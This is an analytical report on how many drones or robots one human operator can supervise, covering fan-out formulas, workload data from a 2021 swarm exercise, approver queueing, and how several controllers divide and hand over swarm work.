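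Suppose a drone can search for 120 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 20 seconds. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, explain the calculation with a timeline. After helping the drone, the operator has 120 seconds free. In that time they can help six other drones for 20 seconds each, and they finish just as the original drone needs them again. One person can therefore supervise seven drones:

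fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7

This is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that drones need help one at a time, that the operator is never idle while a drone needs help, and that the operator always chooses the right drone to help. But a gust of wind might disrupt all seven drones at once. The operator would then have to help them in turn, and the last would wait two minutes.

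To allow for such delays, Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to interaction time. If each drone also waits 20 seconds for attention, fan-out falls from seven to four:

fan-out = 120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 4

Cummings and Mitchell offer the new figure as a more cautious upper limit. It is not an exact count either, because the operator may spend part of that wait helping another drone.

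A rule of thumb that operators should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time also gives a limit of four drones in this example. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse above that level. Each drone needs 20 seconds of help in every 140, and 70 per cent of 140 seconds is 98, which is enough to help four drones but not five.

Experiments with individually directed robots have produced similar numbers. In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell list, one person managed between one and 12 aircraft, or between one and eight ground vehicles. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight in a simulated search by Olsen and Wood, who proposed the fan-out formula. It also reports that some tasks have no such plateau, so eight is not a general human limit.

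### Robots that wait because nobody has noticed

A robot may have to wait for help because the operator is busy with another robot or doesn't know that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured both delays in an experiment with 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets. In two half-hour missions, each person supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft flew pre-planned routes, and the operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened and make sure each aircraft armed and fired on time.

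Aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds because of unnoticed problems, compared with 35 seconds because of queues. Typically, an operator forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a threat area. Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier missions and 72 per cent in the harder ones.

The participants used four planning aids. One showed the schedule as a table of times and another as a timeline. A third also highlighted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. This third aid seems to have done harm, because operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, which put the operator on the loop.

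Including the waiting times lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the aid, with the smallest drop for automatic firing. These percentages are rough, since only three people used each aid and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. The size of the gap between waiting times from unnoticed problems and from queues is more informative. A faster way to help a robot does little if the operator has not noticed that it needs help.

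### Orders to a group and help for one robot

If one person supervised 60 drones individually and spent 20 seconds helping each, every drone would have to work unaided for 59 × 20 seconds, or almost 20 minutes, at a time. That is close to the longest CCAST's drones could fly on one battery.

Ordering a whole group at once avoids this limit because it takes about the same effort for six drones as for 60. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* compares this with two harder cases. If every robot needs its own order, the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. If the robots also have to work closely together, the effort can grow faster. For example, an operator who has two vehicles push the corners of a box must switch back and forth between them to keep the box straight.

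Group orders can also work when the swarm changes. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) argues that an operator should be able to give the same order to swarms of different sizes, and that software should adapt the order when robots fail, lose contact or join. CCAST's plays worked partly this way, because the operator could ask for a building survey and let the dispatcher find the drones.

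An operator gives up some control to supervise more robots. *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019) notes that a few commands, such as a target position, can direct a large swarm but don't allow fine control of single robots. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a simulation where people influenced 25 robots through one helper, much as a shepherd uses a dog. Ready-made herding manoeuvres improved performance and reduced workload, but they may have left users with too few options when the swarm split up.

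Group orders don't remove the work of helping individual robots. Suppose each of the 60 drones has one problem every half hour that takes the operator 20 seconds to solve. Solving them all would take 20 minutes of every half hour, or 67 per cent of the operator's time. With 100 drones, it would take more than 33 minutes of every half hour. The operator would need drones that fail less often, or software that deals with more of the failures, because a better command language would not reduce this work.

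Switching between robots adds to the operator's work, because the operator has to remember or work out what each one was doing. A NASA presentation on controlling several aircraft describes a performance "bottleneck" when operators toggle between them, along with higher workload and poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell could tell when an operator selected an aircraft, but not when the operator had understood its situation, so it remained unclear how much switching hindered operators.

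### The commanders at Fort Campbell

The final OFFSET exercise, in November 2021, was a rare chance to measure an operator's workload with a large swarm of real vehicles. Adams and colleagues collected data on CCAST's two swarm commanders during 12 of the team's 20 shifts. Eight of the 12 took place at the mock town. Rain moved the other four to a hotel conference room, where the commanders directed only simulated vehicles.

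Workload is the demand a job makes on a person's attention, senses, speech and movement. To estimate it, Adams and colleagues had each commander wear a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a meter on the table recorded noise. Software divided the recordings into 30-second windows, and separate neural networks then estimated the cognitive, auditory, speech and physical parts of the workload. The researchers took the visual part from an existing model and combined all five into a score out of 100.

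The software produced a score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload, meaning too little to do. About every ten minutes, the experimenter also asked the commander to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

Of 12,181 usable scores, representing about 17 hours, 377 (3.1 per cent) showed overload and none showed underload. Adams and colleagues give the overload figure as 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the 11,804 normal scores instead of the total.

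The table gives the results for each shift and labels the commanders A and B. The vehicle counts come from the pre-mission briefings, so they include vehicles that never left the launch zone. The table gives a range where the listed total does not match the sum of its parts.

| Shift | Commander | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Average workload | Scores showing overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
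| 11 Nov, 13:00 | A | 0 | 80 | 45 | 0.9% |
| 11 Nov, 15:00 | A | 0 | 26 | 52 | 9.5% |
| 11 Nov, 16:30 | B | 0 | 26 | 48 | 0% |
| 11 Nov, 18:00 | A | 0 | 17, then 93 | 44 | 0% |
| 12 Nov, 08:30 | B | 54–55 | 25 | 49 | 3.3% |
| 13 Nov, 14:30 | A | 74 | 20 | 44 | 2.2% |
| 14 Nov, 08:00 | A | 86–93 | Up to 118 | 43 | 0.5% |
| 16 Nov, 10:00 | B | 91 | 30 | 50 | 7.7% |
| 17 Nov, 12:00 | B | 118, later 81 | Up to 125 | 50 | 6.1% |
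| 17 Nov, 14:00 | A | 31 | 0 | 42 | 0% |
| 18 Nov, 10:00 | B | 27 | 0 | 48 | 2.3% |
| 18 Nov, 13:30 | A, with B | 140 | 50 | 42 | 0% |

Both commanders directed the swarm on the last shift, but only A's workload was measured.

Workload had little to do with the size of the swarm. Commander B's workload averaged 48 with 27 real vehicles and 50 with 91 real and 30 simulated ones. Commander A's averaged 42 with 31 vehicles and 44 with 94. Workload differed more between the two commanders than between a small swarm and one about three times its size. A hotel shift with 26 simulated vehicles had the highest average workload and the largest share of overload.

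One would expect this if most of the work consisted of giving orders to groups. It is not proof, because during the two shifts with the fewest real vehicles at the mock town, Northrop Grumman's team was also operating in the other half of the town, and its vehicles appeared on CCAST's display and slowed the software.

### What triggered overload

Of the 377 overload scores, 127 came on 16 November, the visitors' day, and 70 of those came in the first 35 minutes, while the visitors were watching. Commander B normally gave the drones time to find their own way around blockages, but stepped in early to get them moving when there was an audience.

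The highest score of the exercise, 70.2, came at 10:07, when the commander was trying to find out which drones were still blocked above the launch area and whether the ones coming back had finished their tasks or been neutralised. The longest continuous overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. The commander was also checking the state of individual vehicles then, trying to work out how many were still active, how many were neutralised and how many drones needed new batteries.

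An even longer overload, of 4 minutes 15 seconds, occurred the next day at 12:44. The radio network kept failing, and the team had just restarted its software with 30 simulated vehicles. Hardly any vehicles were moving, and the commander was writing orders for specific ones but could not get the system to carry them out. About half an hour later, with the system working, the same commander's scores stayed mostly in the normal range even though more than 100 simulated vehicles were at work.

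In interviews afterwards, both commanders said that choosing vehicles one by one increased their workload. One described being "stuck in the mud" whenever the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose them. On some shifts the software did not distinguish between real and simulated drones when it assigned tasks, so Commander A had to pick only the simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone near the safety crew.

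The same commander recalled that the display ran at least half a minute behind the vehicles, and called this "flying blind". Positioning vehicles precisely was also hard work, because an operator might need to place a waypoint within two feet of a marker when neither the marker's position nor the vehicle's was certain.

Both commanders mentioned conversations with teammates as a source of workload, and one singled out a colleague who switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new tasks. Fan-out formulas do not include the time an operator spends explaining the swarm to other people.

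### How far to trust the scores

The missing visual measurement is the most serious weakness. An eye tracker would not fit with the virtual-reality headset, so the software used an average value from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. That value stayed the same when the display filled with vehicles. Commander A gave vision 35 per cent of the total weight, more than any other part of the job. The scores may therefore have missed some overload and understated the effect of swarm size.

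Other sensors failed. The noise meter worked on only five shifts, and on those it provided only 22 per cent of the readings. Adams and colleagues filled the gaps with random values around the average. Speech data were missing from six of the 12 shifts, including all four at the hotel, so the high scores on the 26-vehicle shift deserve particular caution.

Stress may have raised some of the software's workload estimates. At the start of the visitors' day, the software estimated commander B's physical workload at 61 out of 100. The commander rated it at 18 and stress at 83.5. Adams and colleagues think a racing heart made the software overestimate physical effort. The commanders also tended to rate their overall workload lower than the software did, at an average of 33 compared with 47.

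Both commanders had helped develop the system, so they could sometimes fix faults during a shift, as commander B did when a play failed to appear on the display. Newly trained soldiers probably could not do this, although a more mature system would probably fail less often.

Adams and colleagues ask in their title whether one person can supervise 100 robots, and their answer is an emphatic yes. Their evidence for real vehicles falls a little short of that number. In the first 35 minutes of the visitors' day, commander B deployed 74 different real vehicles, many of them more than once. The count reached 103 only after simulated vehicles joined. The clearest case of more than 100 vehicles working at once under one commander, on 17 November, also involved simulated vehicles.

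Workload is also only part of supervision. A commander can have a comfortable workload score while a drone hovers unnoticed behind a building until its battery runs out. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, such unnoticed problems accounted for most of the time vehicles spent waiting. The Fort Campbell test would have been stronger if researchers had timed how long each stuck vehicle waited for help.

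### When the swarm grows or shrinks

Swarms rarely stay the same size throughout a mission, because drones crash, run low on power or join late. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect people. The 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

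One group of 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, with the size staying the same or changing by two from one clip to the next. After a small reduction, workload was equal to or higher than when the size had not changed. For example, ten drones would tend to feel at least as demanding after a clip of 12 as after another clip of ten. Hunt and colleagues call this lingering effort "workload residue". After a small increase, workload was equal or lower, as though people had adjusted gradually to the larger swarm.

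The other 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones that grew or shrank by up to 16 drones at a time. Changes of four still showed the easing-in effect, but the residual effect was weaker. With changes of eight or more, both effects on workload faded and accuracy began to shift, falling after large increases and improving after large reductions. Several participants said sudden increases made them feel stressed or panicked.

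Hunt and colleagues had predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, but the ratings they collected show the reverse. They nevertheless count the result as support for their prediction, suggesting that a large change shocks people into a mental "reset" that cancels the effects of the previous clip. That might be true, but the experiment did not test for a reset directly. The small effects could also arise because somebody who has just rated a clip 5 is inclined to give the next one a 5 as well.

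They advise adding drones a few at a time and, where possible, removing many at once. The advice on additions is easier to accept, since large increases also reduced accuracy. In the radar search plan, the drones take off in waves of 20, which is larger than any change in the experiment. Smaller waves might be easier to follow, but they would delay the search.

The experiment provides less evidence about how many drones a person can direct. The participants gave no orders, and they looked at every drone individually, which is the part of supervision that group orders do not make easier. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could usually report a missing drone automatically.

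### Boredom and underload

Operators may stop paying attention if more automation leaves them with little to do. Cummings and Mitchell note that situation awareness can fall when workload is high, because tasks compete for attention, and when it is low, because people become bored or complacent. A problem may then go unnoticed for seconds or minutes.

In the radar search, the drones might need no input for ten minutes. Then one reports a possible radar, and the operator has to understand the scene quickly enough to decide whether to send five drones to photograph it. The operator's average workload over the whole mission could be low even though this moment is demanding. Adding drones would not solve the problem, because it might only increase the work that follows the quiet period.

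Researchers call operators' loss of engagement the out-of-the-loop effect. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) studied it with 28 people and eight real robots. The paper treats operators' roles and the kinds of command available to them as ways to keep people involved. Varying the workload may also help. Hunt and colleagues cite a drone-control experiment in which people performed better when their workload rose and fell than when it stayed constant.

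The scores at Fort Campbell could hardly have detected underload, so its absence from them is not reassuring. At 14:20 on 18 November, commander A scored 36 while doing nothing but waiting for commander B to start the plan. Twenty minutes later, with the vehicles out of contact, the score was 34. The software had filled in average values for vision and speech, which kept the total well above the underload threshold of 25 even when the commander was idle.

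### Announced ratios and the people they leave out

Armed forces and companies often describe a swarm by the number of vehicles per operator. At Fort Campbell, Northrop Grumman's team had one user control 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. That user turned a mission plan into group tactics and watched for new information. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* lists four other roles. A commander set the objectives and changed the plan, a health engineer dealt with faulty robots and the network, a field operations officer managed launches and safety, and support staff recovered vehicles and prepared them to go out again.

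The team had settled on these five roles over several exercises, based on how much one person could handle without overload. If one person filled each of the three roles that involved the control software, the ratio was 58 vehicles per person, not counting field staff. The team expected to need fewer field staff as the technology matured.

CCAST's commanders likewise relied on safety spotters, a crew who changed batteries, and a colleague who set up the dispatcher. A team member also told the commander which plans and plays to use. "One operator" meant that only one person gave orders to the swarm, though that person did not make all the decisions.

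More recent announcements tend to give less detail. In January 2025, Sweden presented a swarm with control software that Saab helped design. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video in which ten quadcopters take off in formation and send pictures of a snowy forest to operators on the ground. Saab said that a single operator could assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone. The video shows ten drones on a simple flight, but not how the operator would cope if three of them lost contact, or how many swarms one person could manage.

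Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let drones work together under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports that the Israeli company Aeronautics says it has already demonstrated one operator controlling multiple aircraft. But "multiple" could mean two, and simulations had shown long before that one operator could manage two.

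The number of vehicles says little unless one also knows what the operator did.

| Demonstration | Vehicles | Operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Intel at the Winter Olympics | 1,218 | Ran a light show planned in advance |
| Northrop Grumman at Fort Campbell | 174 | Turned a mission plan into group tactics |
| CCAST on 16 November 2021 | 91 real, 30 simulated | Started the plan, ordered plays and dealt with blocked drones |
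| Saab's software in Sweden | 10 in the video | Could assign tasks to one or more swarms |
| Auterion in Maryland | 5 | Marked five patches on a tank and pressed a button to attack |

Ranking these systems by vehicles per operator would put the light show first, although its pilot had the least to decide.

A more useful announcement would include how many vehicles were working at the same time, how often the operator had to help one of them, and how many other people were needed. Changing batteries alone can require a large crew. Small swarm drones typically fly for around 30 minutes, according to Gosselin-Malo, so to keep 60 of them in the air, a ground crew would have to replace two drones or their batteries every minute.

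## Dividing the work among several controllers

If a swarm is too much for one person to control, a force can add controllers, but they then have the extra work of keeping each other informed.

### By sub-swarm or by function

Two controllers could each take 30 of the 60 drones, with one in charge of the six northern blocks and the other in charge of the southern ones. Three controllers could instead divide the work by function, with a goals controller, an approver, and a health controller who looks after the vehicles.

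The same events call for different messages under each arrangement.

| Event | Two controllers, by area | Three controllers, by function |
|---|---|---|
| The radar drives from a northern block into a southern one | North tells south where it is and which drones are following it, and they agree who directs those drones | The goals controller redirects the search and tells the health controller which drones must stay in the air |
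| Six northern drones run low on power | North replaces them, and calls south only to borrow drones | The health controller tells the goals controller which drones will leave and when |
| A caller reports families sheltering in a block | Whoever takes the call tells the other, because drones may enter the block from either half | The goals controller sets a limit around the block and tells the approver why |
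| A drone asks to attack the radar | The controller of that half decides, after checking where the other half's drones are | The approver gets the pictures from the goals controller and the state of the armed drones from the health controller |

Controllers who divide the drones by area can work for long periods without talking, as long as nothing crosses the boundary between their areas. A mobile radar may cross it several times, and the controllers then have to work out who is responsible for it. Dividing the work by function avoids this problem, but almost every event then involves at least two people.

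Dividing by function also lets each person concentrate on one kind of work. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010), in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, saw this in a simulated bomb-clearing task. Eight of their pairs each had six robots that needed close steering to find bombs indoors and eight mine-sweepers that searched marked areas largely by themselves. Nobody assigned roles, but in many pairs one person took over most of the mine-sweeping. The more unequally a pair divided the mine-sweepers, the more mines it found, with a correlation of 0.89 across the eight pairs. Part of this correlation may be an artefact, because a pair that hardly used its mine-sweepers would score low on both specialisation and mines found.

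Controllers can also divide the work according to what each of them can see. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes two field experiments in which Northrop Grumman's OFFSET team tried this. A commander in the rear drew orders on a map of the whole area, while an operator in the field wore an augmented-reality headset that overlaid the swarm's information on the streets. The commander sent routes to the field operator, and the field operator marked no-go zones for the commander.

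### Sixty requests an hour

An approver who handles requests from all 60 drones can become a bottleneck. Suppose the drones send 60 requests an hour, for example to photograph a vehicle from close up or to follow it out of the search area, and each takes an average of 45 seconds to review. The approver is then busy for 45 minutes of every hour, which seems to leave plenty of slack. But the requests come at random moments, so many arrive while the approver is still working on earlier ones. On average, a request waits more than two minutes before its review begins:

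wait = review time × share of time busy ÷ share of time free = 45 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 135 seconds

If a second approver takes half the drones, each person receives 30 requests an hour and is busy 37.5 per cent of the time. The same formula then gives an average wait of 27 seconds. If the two instead take requests from a common queue, the wait is shorter still:

wait = 45 × 0.375² ÷ (1 − 0.375²) = about 7 seconds

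The common queue is faster because no request waits for one approver while the other is free. *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014) cites a proof that, under the same assumptions as these formulas, a common queue always gives a shorter average wait than separate queues.

Those assumptions are fairly strict. They require that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. They also require that approvers take requests in order of arrival and have no other work, and that every request waits until it is reviewed. If each review took exactly 45 seconds, the average wait for the lone approver would halve to about 68 seconds.

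The formulas also assume that both approvers can review any request equally quickly. But someone who has been watching the northern blocks all morning will probably judge a northern request faster than a colleague who has not. With separate queues, a request takes an average of 72 seconds from arrival to decision, made up of 27 seconds of waiting and 45 seconds of review. A common queue loses its advantage if unfamiliarity raises the average review time above about 56 seconds.

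A lone approver also has little spare capacity if the drones make more requests. At 70 requests an hour, the average wait rises from 135 to 315 seconds, while two approvers sharing a queue would keep it to about 11 seconds. At 80 requests an hour, the lone approver's queue would keep growing throughout the mission.

The least realistic assumption is probably that requests arrive independently. Several drones may detect the same lorry within seconds and all request instructions. If ten requests arrive at once and each takes exactly 45 seconds, the last one waits 405 seconds with one approver and 180 seconds with two. Adding the second approver cuts that wait by only a little more than half, whereas it cut the average wait by a factor of about 18 when requests arrived independently.

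Separate queues perform worst if the whole burst comes from one half of the city. The northern controller then has ten requests and needs nearly seven minutes to reach the last, while the southern controller has nothing to do. By then the lorry may have gone. Gao and colleagues allow for this in their own simulation, where a request that waits too long leaves the queue unanswered.

### Sharing 24 robots or taking 12 each

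A research group that included Michael Lewis and Katia Sycara ran several early experiments on whether controllers should share robots or each have their own. Pairs of people used 24 simulated robots to search a building for victims. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) compared pairs in which each person had 12 robots with pairs who shared all 24, as call-centre staff share incoming calls. People with their own robots searched slightly more ground but found no more victims.

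Those participants had to plot the robots' routes themselves. The group later added robots that planned their own routes, which improved performance, but Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010) called the effects of team organisation "equivocal" in *Teams for Teams*. In *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, however, Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) found signs that the automation weakened situation awareness.

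Pairs of operators who share robots still have to decide who does what. Wang, Lewis and Chien (2010), in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, studied how 30 such pairs organised themselves. Eleven pairs controlled all the robots jointly, 12 split them into two groups, and seven never settled on one method. Pairs with joint control found more victims and marked their positions more accurately than pairs who split the robots.

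This is weaker evidence for joint control than it seems. Eight of the 11 joint pairs had robots that planned their own routes, while nine of the 12 split pairs had to plot routes by hand. Pairs with the automatic robots found more victims (15.9 on average, compared with 12.3). An analysis that accounted for the automation still found that team organisation made a difference to the number of victims found per area searched. But the pairs had chosen their own methods, so people who already worked well together may have preferred joint control.

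Gao and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning each of 24 pairs either to share 24 robots or to control 12 per person. The two kinds of pair did not differ significantly in victims found, victims missed or errors, but sharing may have spread the work more evenly. The busier member of a sharing pair reported a lower workload than the busier member of a divided pair, while the less busy members reported about the same. This would fit with people helping a partner who was falling behind, which Gao and colleagues call backup behaviour. The analysis overstated the certainty of the difference in workload by treating three sessions by the same people as independent.

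Sharing pairs also talked more, for an average of 178 seconds in a 25-minute session compared with 53 seconds for divided pairs. The talk may have been worth the time, since the sharing pairs who spoke more tended to make fewer errors.

Whetten and colleagues compared pairs with people working alone and found that a second person reduced workload more than they improved results. In the task with both bombs and mines, a lone operator found an average of 28 mines in 20 minutes, while a pair found 30.5. The easy mines lay around the entrances to buildings, so there was little left for a second person to find quickly. But each member of a pair answered 42 per cent more of a commander's questions than a lone operator did, and reported 27 per cent less time pressure. That spare capacity might be more useful on a mission with bursts of requests.

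In all these experiments the robots worked mostly independently, so one person could take over a robot without disrupting the others. But the drones in a swarm respond to each other, so a controller who borrows five of them to inspect a car park may open a gap in a colleague's search or break a radio relay.

### Swarm crews in Ukraine

Ukrainian units have divided the work by function in combat, using software from the Ukrainian-US company Swarmer. According to Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), the software cuts the crew for a mission from nine people to three: a mission planner, a navigator and a drone operator.

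Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which retells a Wall Street Journal report, describes a night attack with three drones. Swarmer's chief executive said that the operator chooses a search area and commands the drones to attack once they have located the target. One drone finds the target and plots a route, and the others decide when to drop their bombs. This description does not make clear whether the operator gives the order before or after seeing the target, which matters a great deal for the approval of force.

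Swarms usually seem to have three drones. Ukraine's Arms Monitor cites an officer whose unit typically flies three, and who said other units had used up to eight and tests had reached 25. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that the officer's unit had used the swarm system more than a hundred times in a year.

A typical mission therefore has three people for three drones, the same ratio as one pilot per drone. The saving is in jobs other than piloting. Nine people would fit three separate crews, each with its own planner, navigator and operator, although the accounts do not break the nine down this way. With eight drones, a crew of three would have nearly three drones per person, but the published figures do not show whether the crew stayed at three.

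These numbers come from the company and from what appears to be a single officer, so they are weak evidence of Ukrainian practice as a whole. Swarmer's founder told Defense One that users had carried out more than 70,000 operations with its software, but an operation need not involve a swarm. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Ukraine has not used swarms on any meaningful scale and that current technology is better described as one operator with several platforms.

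The head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre was also cautious, saying in May 2026 that drone swarms were "currently in the testing phase" (Malay Mail, 2026). Swarmer's US chief executive told the same reporters that the company had deployed early swarm technology in combat since April 2024. Both statements can be true if small groups of drones are in use while larger, more independent swarms are still being tested. In the system Malay Mail describes, software sends several drones to an area, then hands control to human pilots.

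### Handing drones to another controller

Controllers may also have to hand drones to each other, for example when the radar drives south or a shift ends. The US Marine Corps tried a simple case in California in May 2026. *US Marine Corps tests using helicopter as mobile drone command center* (Sampson, 2026) reports that Marines on the ground launched a Neros Archer, a small attack drone that its operator steers by live video. They then transferred control to operators in a UH-1Y helicopter circling miles away. The Marines wanted to know whether helicopters could extend the reach of such drones.

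*Live Airborne Exchange of UAS Control* (Simpson, 2023) describes a British trial in which two helicopter crews exchanged control of a drone in flight, using tablets and radios they had carried aboard. QinetiQ, which ran the trial, called it a European first.

Handing over even one drone safely takes several steps. The first controller offers the drone, and the second checks the radio link and the video before accepting. The drone then switches to the second controller's commands and sends both controllers a confirmation. The first controller has to keep watching until that confirmation arrives, or the drone may fly for a while with nobody in charge.

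The operators in the Marines' helicopter needed little more than the drone's video and its controls. A controller who takes over 30 drones also needs to know which tasks are under way, what limits and preference weights apply, and which requests are unanswered. If the previous controller forbade low flight over the block where families are sheltering, the new controller needs to know both the order and the reason for it. Otherwise, the new controller may cancel it as unnecessary.

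Lost radio messages can split a sub-swarm between its old and new controllers, which cannot happen with a single drone. If each of the 30 drones has a 99 per cent chance of registering the change of controller, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one does not. That drone will still be set to take orders from the old controller, who may already have turned to another task. The software therefore has to list the drones that have confirmed the change, rather than just report that the sub-swarm has a new controller.

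Allied forces also need their equipment to use the same messages. *Interoperability of Armed Forces Unmanned Systems*, a paper on the European project INTERACT, proposes a standard control station that can hand vehicles over to other stations. The NATO standard STANAG 4817 covers control of unmanned vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. NATO forces first used it to command and control maritime vehicles at the REPMUS exercise in 2024, according to Seapower (2025).

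CMRE, NATO's maritime research centre, supplied the network that connected more than 200 vehicles and sensors during REPMUS and a companion exercise. The network gave headquarters staff a shared picture of both exercises and carried control links to vehicles. This shows that equipment from many sources can share a network, but having several crews direct 200 devices together is much harder than connecting them.

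Lending a few drones may be more useful than handing over a whole sub-swarm. Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß (2023), in *Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators*, tested lending with 26 pairs of people and 20 simulated robots. Each person led a team of robots to tasks that needed between one and 12 of them. The partners could send each other robots in one ten-minute trial but not in another, where they had to bring both teams to any task too large for one team.

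Pairs who could lend robots moved about 24 of them between teams per trial. Their robots travelled 7 per cent less than those of pairs who could not, and most participants found the option useful. But pairs who could lend scored slightly lower on average, 97 points compared with 103, a difference too small to be conclusive. Some people seem to have lost time waiting for borrowed robots to arrive. Being allowed to talk had a clearer benefit, as pairs who could speak averaged 103 points and pairs who could only send requests through the software averaged 96.

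### Conflicting orders and problems nobody owns

Two people who can command the same drone can give it opposite orders. In the bomb-clearing experiment, a robot followed the last order it received. That rule can fail in a swarm, because drones relay messages to one another and may not all receive them in the same sequence. Suppose the goals controller orders five drones to follow the radar just as the health controller recalls them to recharge. Three might receive the recall last and turn back, while the other two follow the radar on nearly empty batteries.

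If each order has a number, all five drones can at least agree on which is the latest. The latest order may not be the right one, so the controllers also need a rule about whose orders take priority. Gao and colleagues used a lock instead. While one person was steering a robot, the other's screen showed that it was in use, and the two had to talk if both wanted it. Locks suit individual robots better than swarms, where changing one preference weight can affect every drone.

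Gaps between roles are harder to notice than conflicts, because no error message appears. For example, a drone might have a full battery and working motors but mud on its lens. The health controller sees that the drone is in good order and the goals controller sees that it has covered its block, so neither has a reason to look at its pictures. A controller in charge of a sub-swarm might find the problem sooner, because the drone's health and coverage are on the same screen.

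When people share a job, each may assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Miyauchi and colleagues mention it as a danger of giving everyone access to all the robots. Some of the behaviour in Wang and colleagues' experiment is consistent with it. Among pairs who plotted routes by hand, an average of about eight of the 24 robots received only one set of directions, and about four received none. But two people may have been too few to direct 24 robots by hand, so overwork could explain the neglect just as well. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by making one named person responsible for each robot and seeing whether the neglect disappeared.

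Communication becomes harder as the crew grows. Two controllers have one line of communication, three have three and six have 15. Gao and colleagues cite research in which a six-person team in a simulated military mission performed better when its members needed to coordinate less. Consultation can also slow decisions. If two approvers sharing a queue spend an extra 15 seconds consulting each other on every request, each decision takes 60 seconds instead of 45, and the average wait rises from about 7 seconds to 20.

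### Letting software assign the work

Software can take over some of this coordination. The simplest version gives each new request to whichever controller is free. The software could also put urgent requests first, so that a question about a moving radar does not wait behind one about photographing a roof. Less urgent requests would then wait longer, and some may go unanswered during a busy spell.

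Gao and colleagues tested software that prompted or forced people to switch robots. If a participant spent more than 30 seconds on one robot, the software beeped and suggested a switch. Another version switched the participant to a randomly chosen robot five seconds later. Neither version changed the number of victims found. But among people who had their own 12 robots, the suggestion reduced the average time between a victim appearing on camera and being marked on the map from 103 to 88 seconds, while the forced switch increased it to 129, probably because people needed time to work out what the new robot was doing. In pairs who shared robots, neither version made a significant difference to that time, perhaps because a free partner could already step in.

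A more advanced program could measure each controller's workload and send requests to the less busy one. But if it counted stress as effort, as CCAST's sensors seem to have done at Fort Campbell, it might take work away from somebody who was nervous but coping. It would also have to balance workload against how well each controller knows the area, since sending a northern request to the less busy southern controller saves no time if that person needs a minute to understand the scene.

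Software can also reduce diffusion of responsibility by assigning each request to one person and showing everyone that person's name. If that person has not opened the request within, say, 20 seconds, the software can pass it to a colleague and notify both. It must then block the first controller from answering, or the drones may receive an approval from one person and a refusal from the other.

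## Seeing what the swarm is doing and correcting it

Suppose the operator of the 60 drones notices five of them leaving block four and flying north. They may be following the radar, returning with low batteries, flying around a crane, or obeying a mistaken order. Recalling them makes sense only if the order was a mistake, so the operator has to find out why they left before recalling them.

To correct a swarm, the operator needs to know where the drones are, how many still work, what the swarm's current aim is and what it will probably do next, such as whether the drones will turn back at the edge of the search area. The operator also needs to know how reliable this information is. If a drone flies at 10 metres a second and its last report is 30 seconds old, it could be anywhere within 300 metres of its marker on the map.

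### Testing what operators know

Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. They usually follow Mica Endsley, who divides it into three levels, which are perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) measured all three levels while 31 people, mostly students, used a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots to a target. The robots could find the target themselves but could not detect hazards. The operator received text alerts about hazards and marked squares on the map for the robots to avoid. Working robots appeared in dark blue, lost ones in light blue and trapped ones in yellow.

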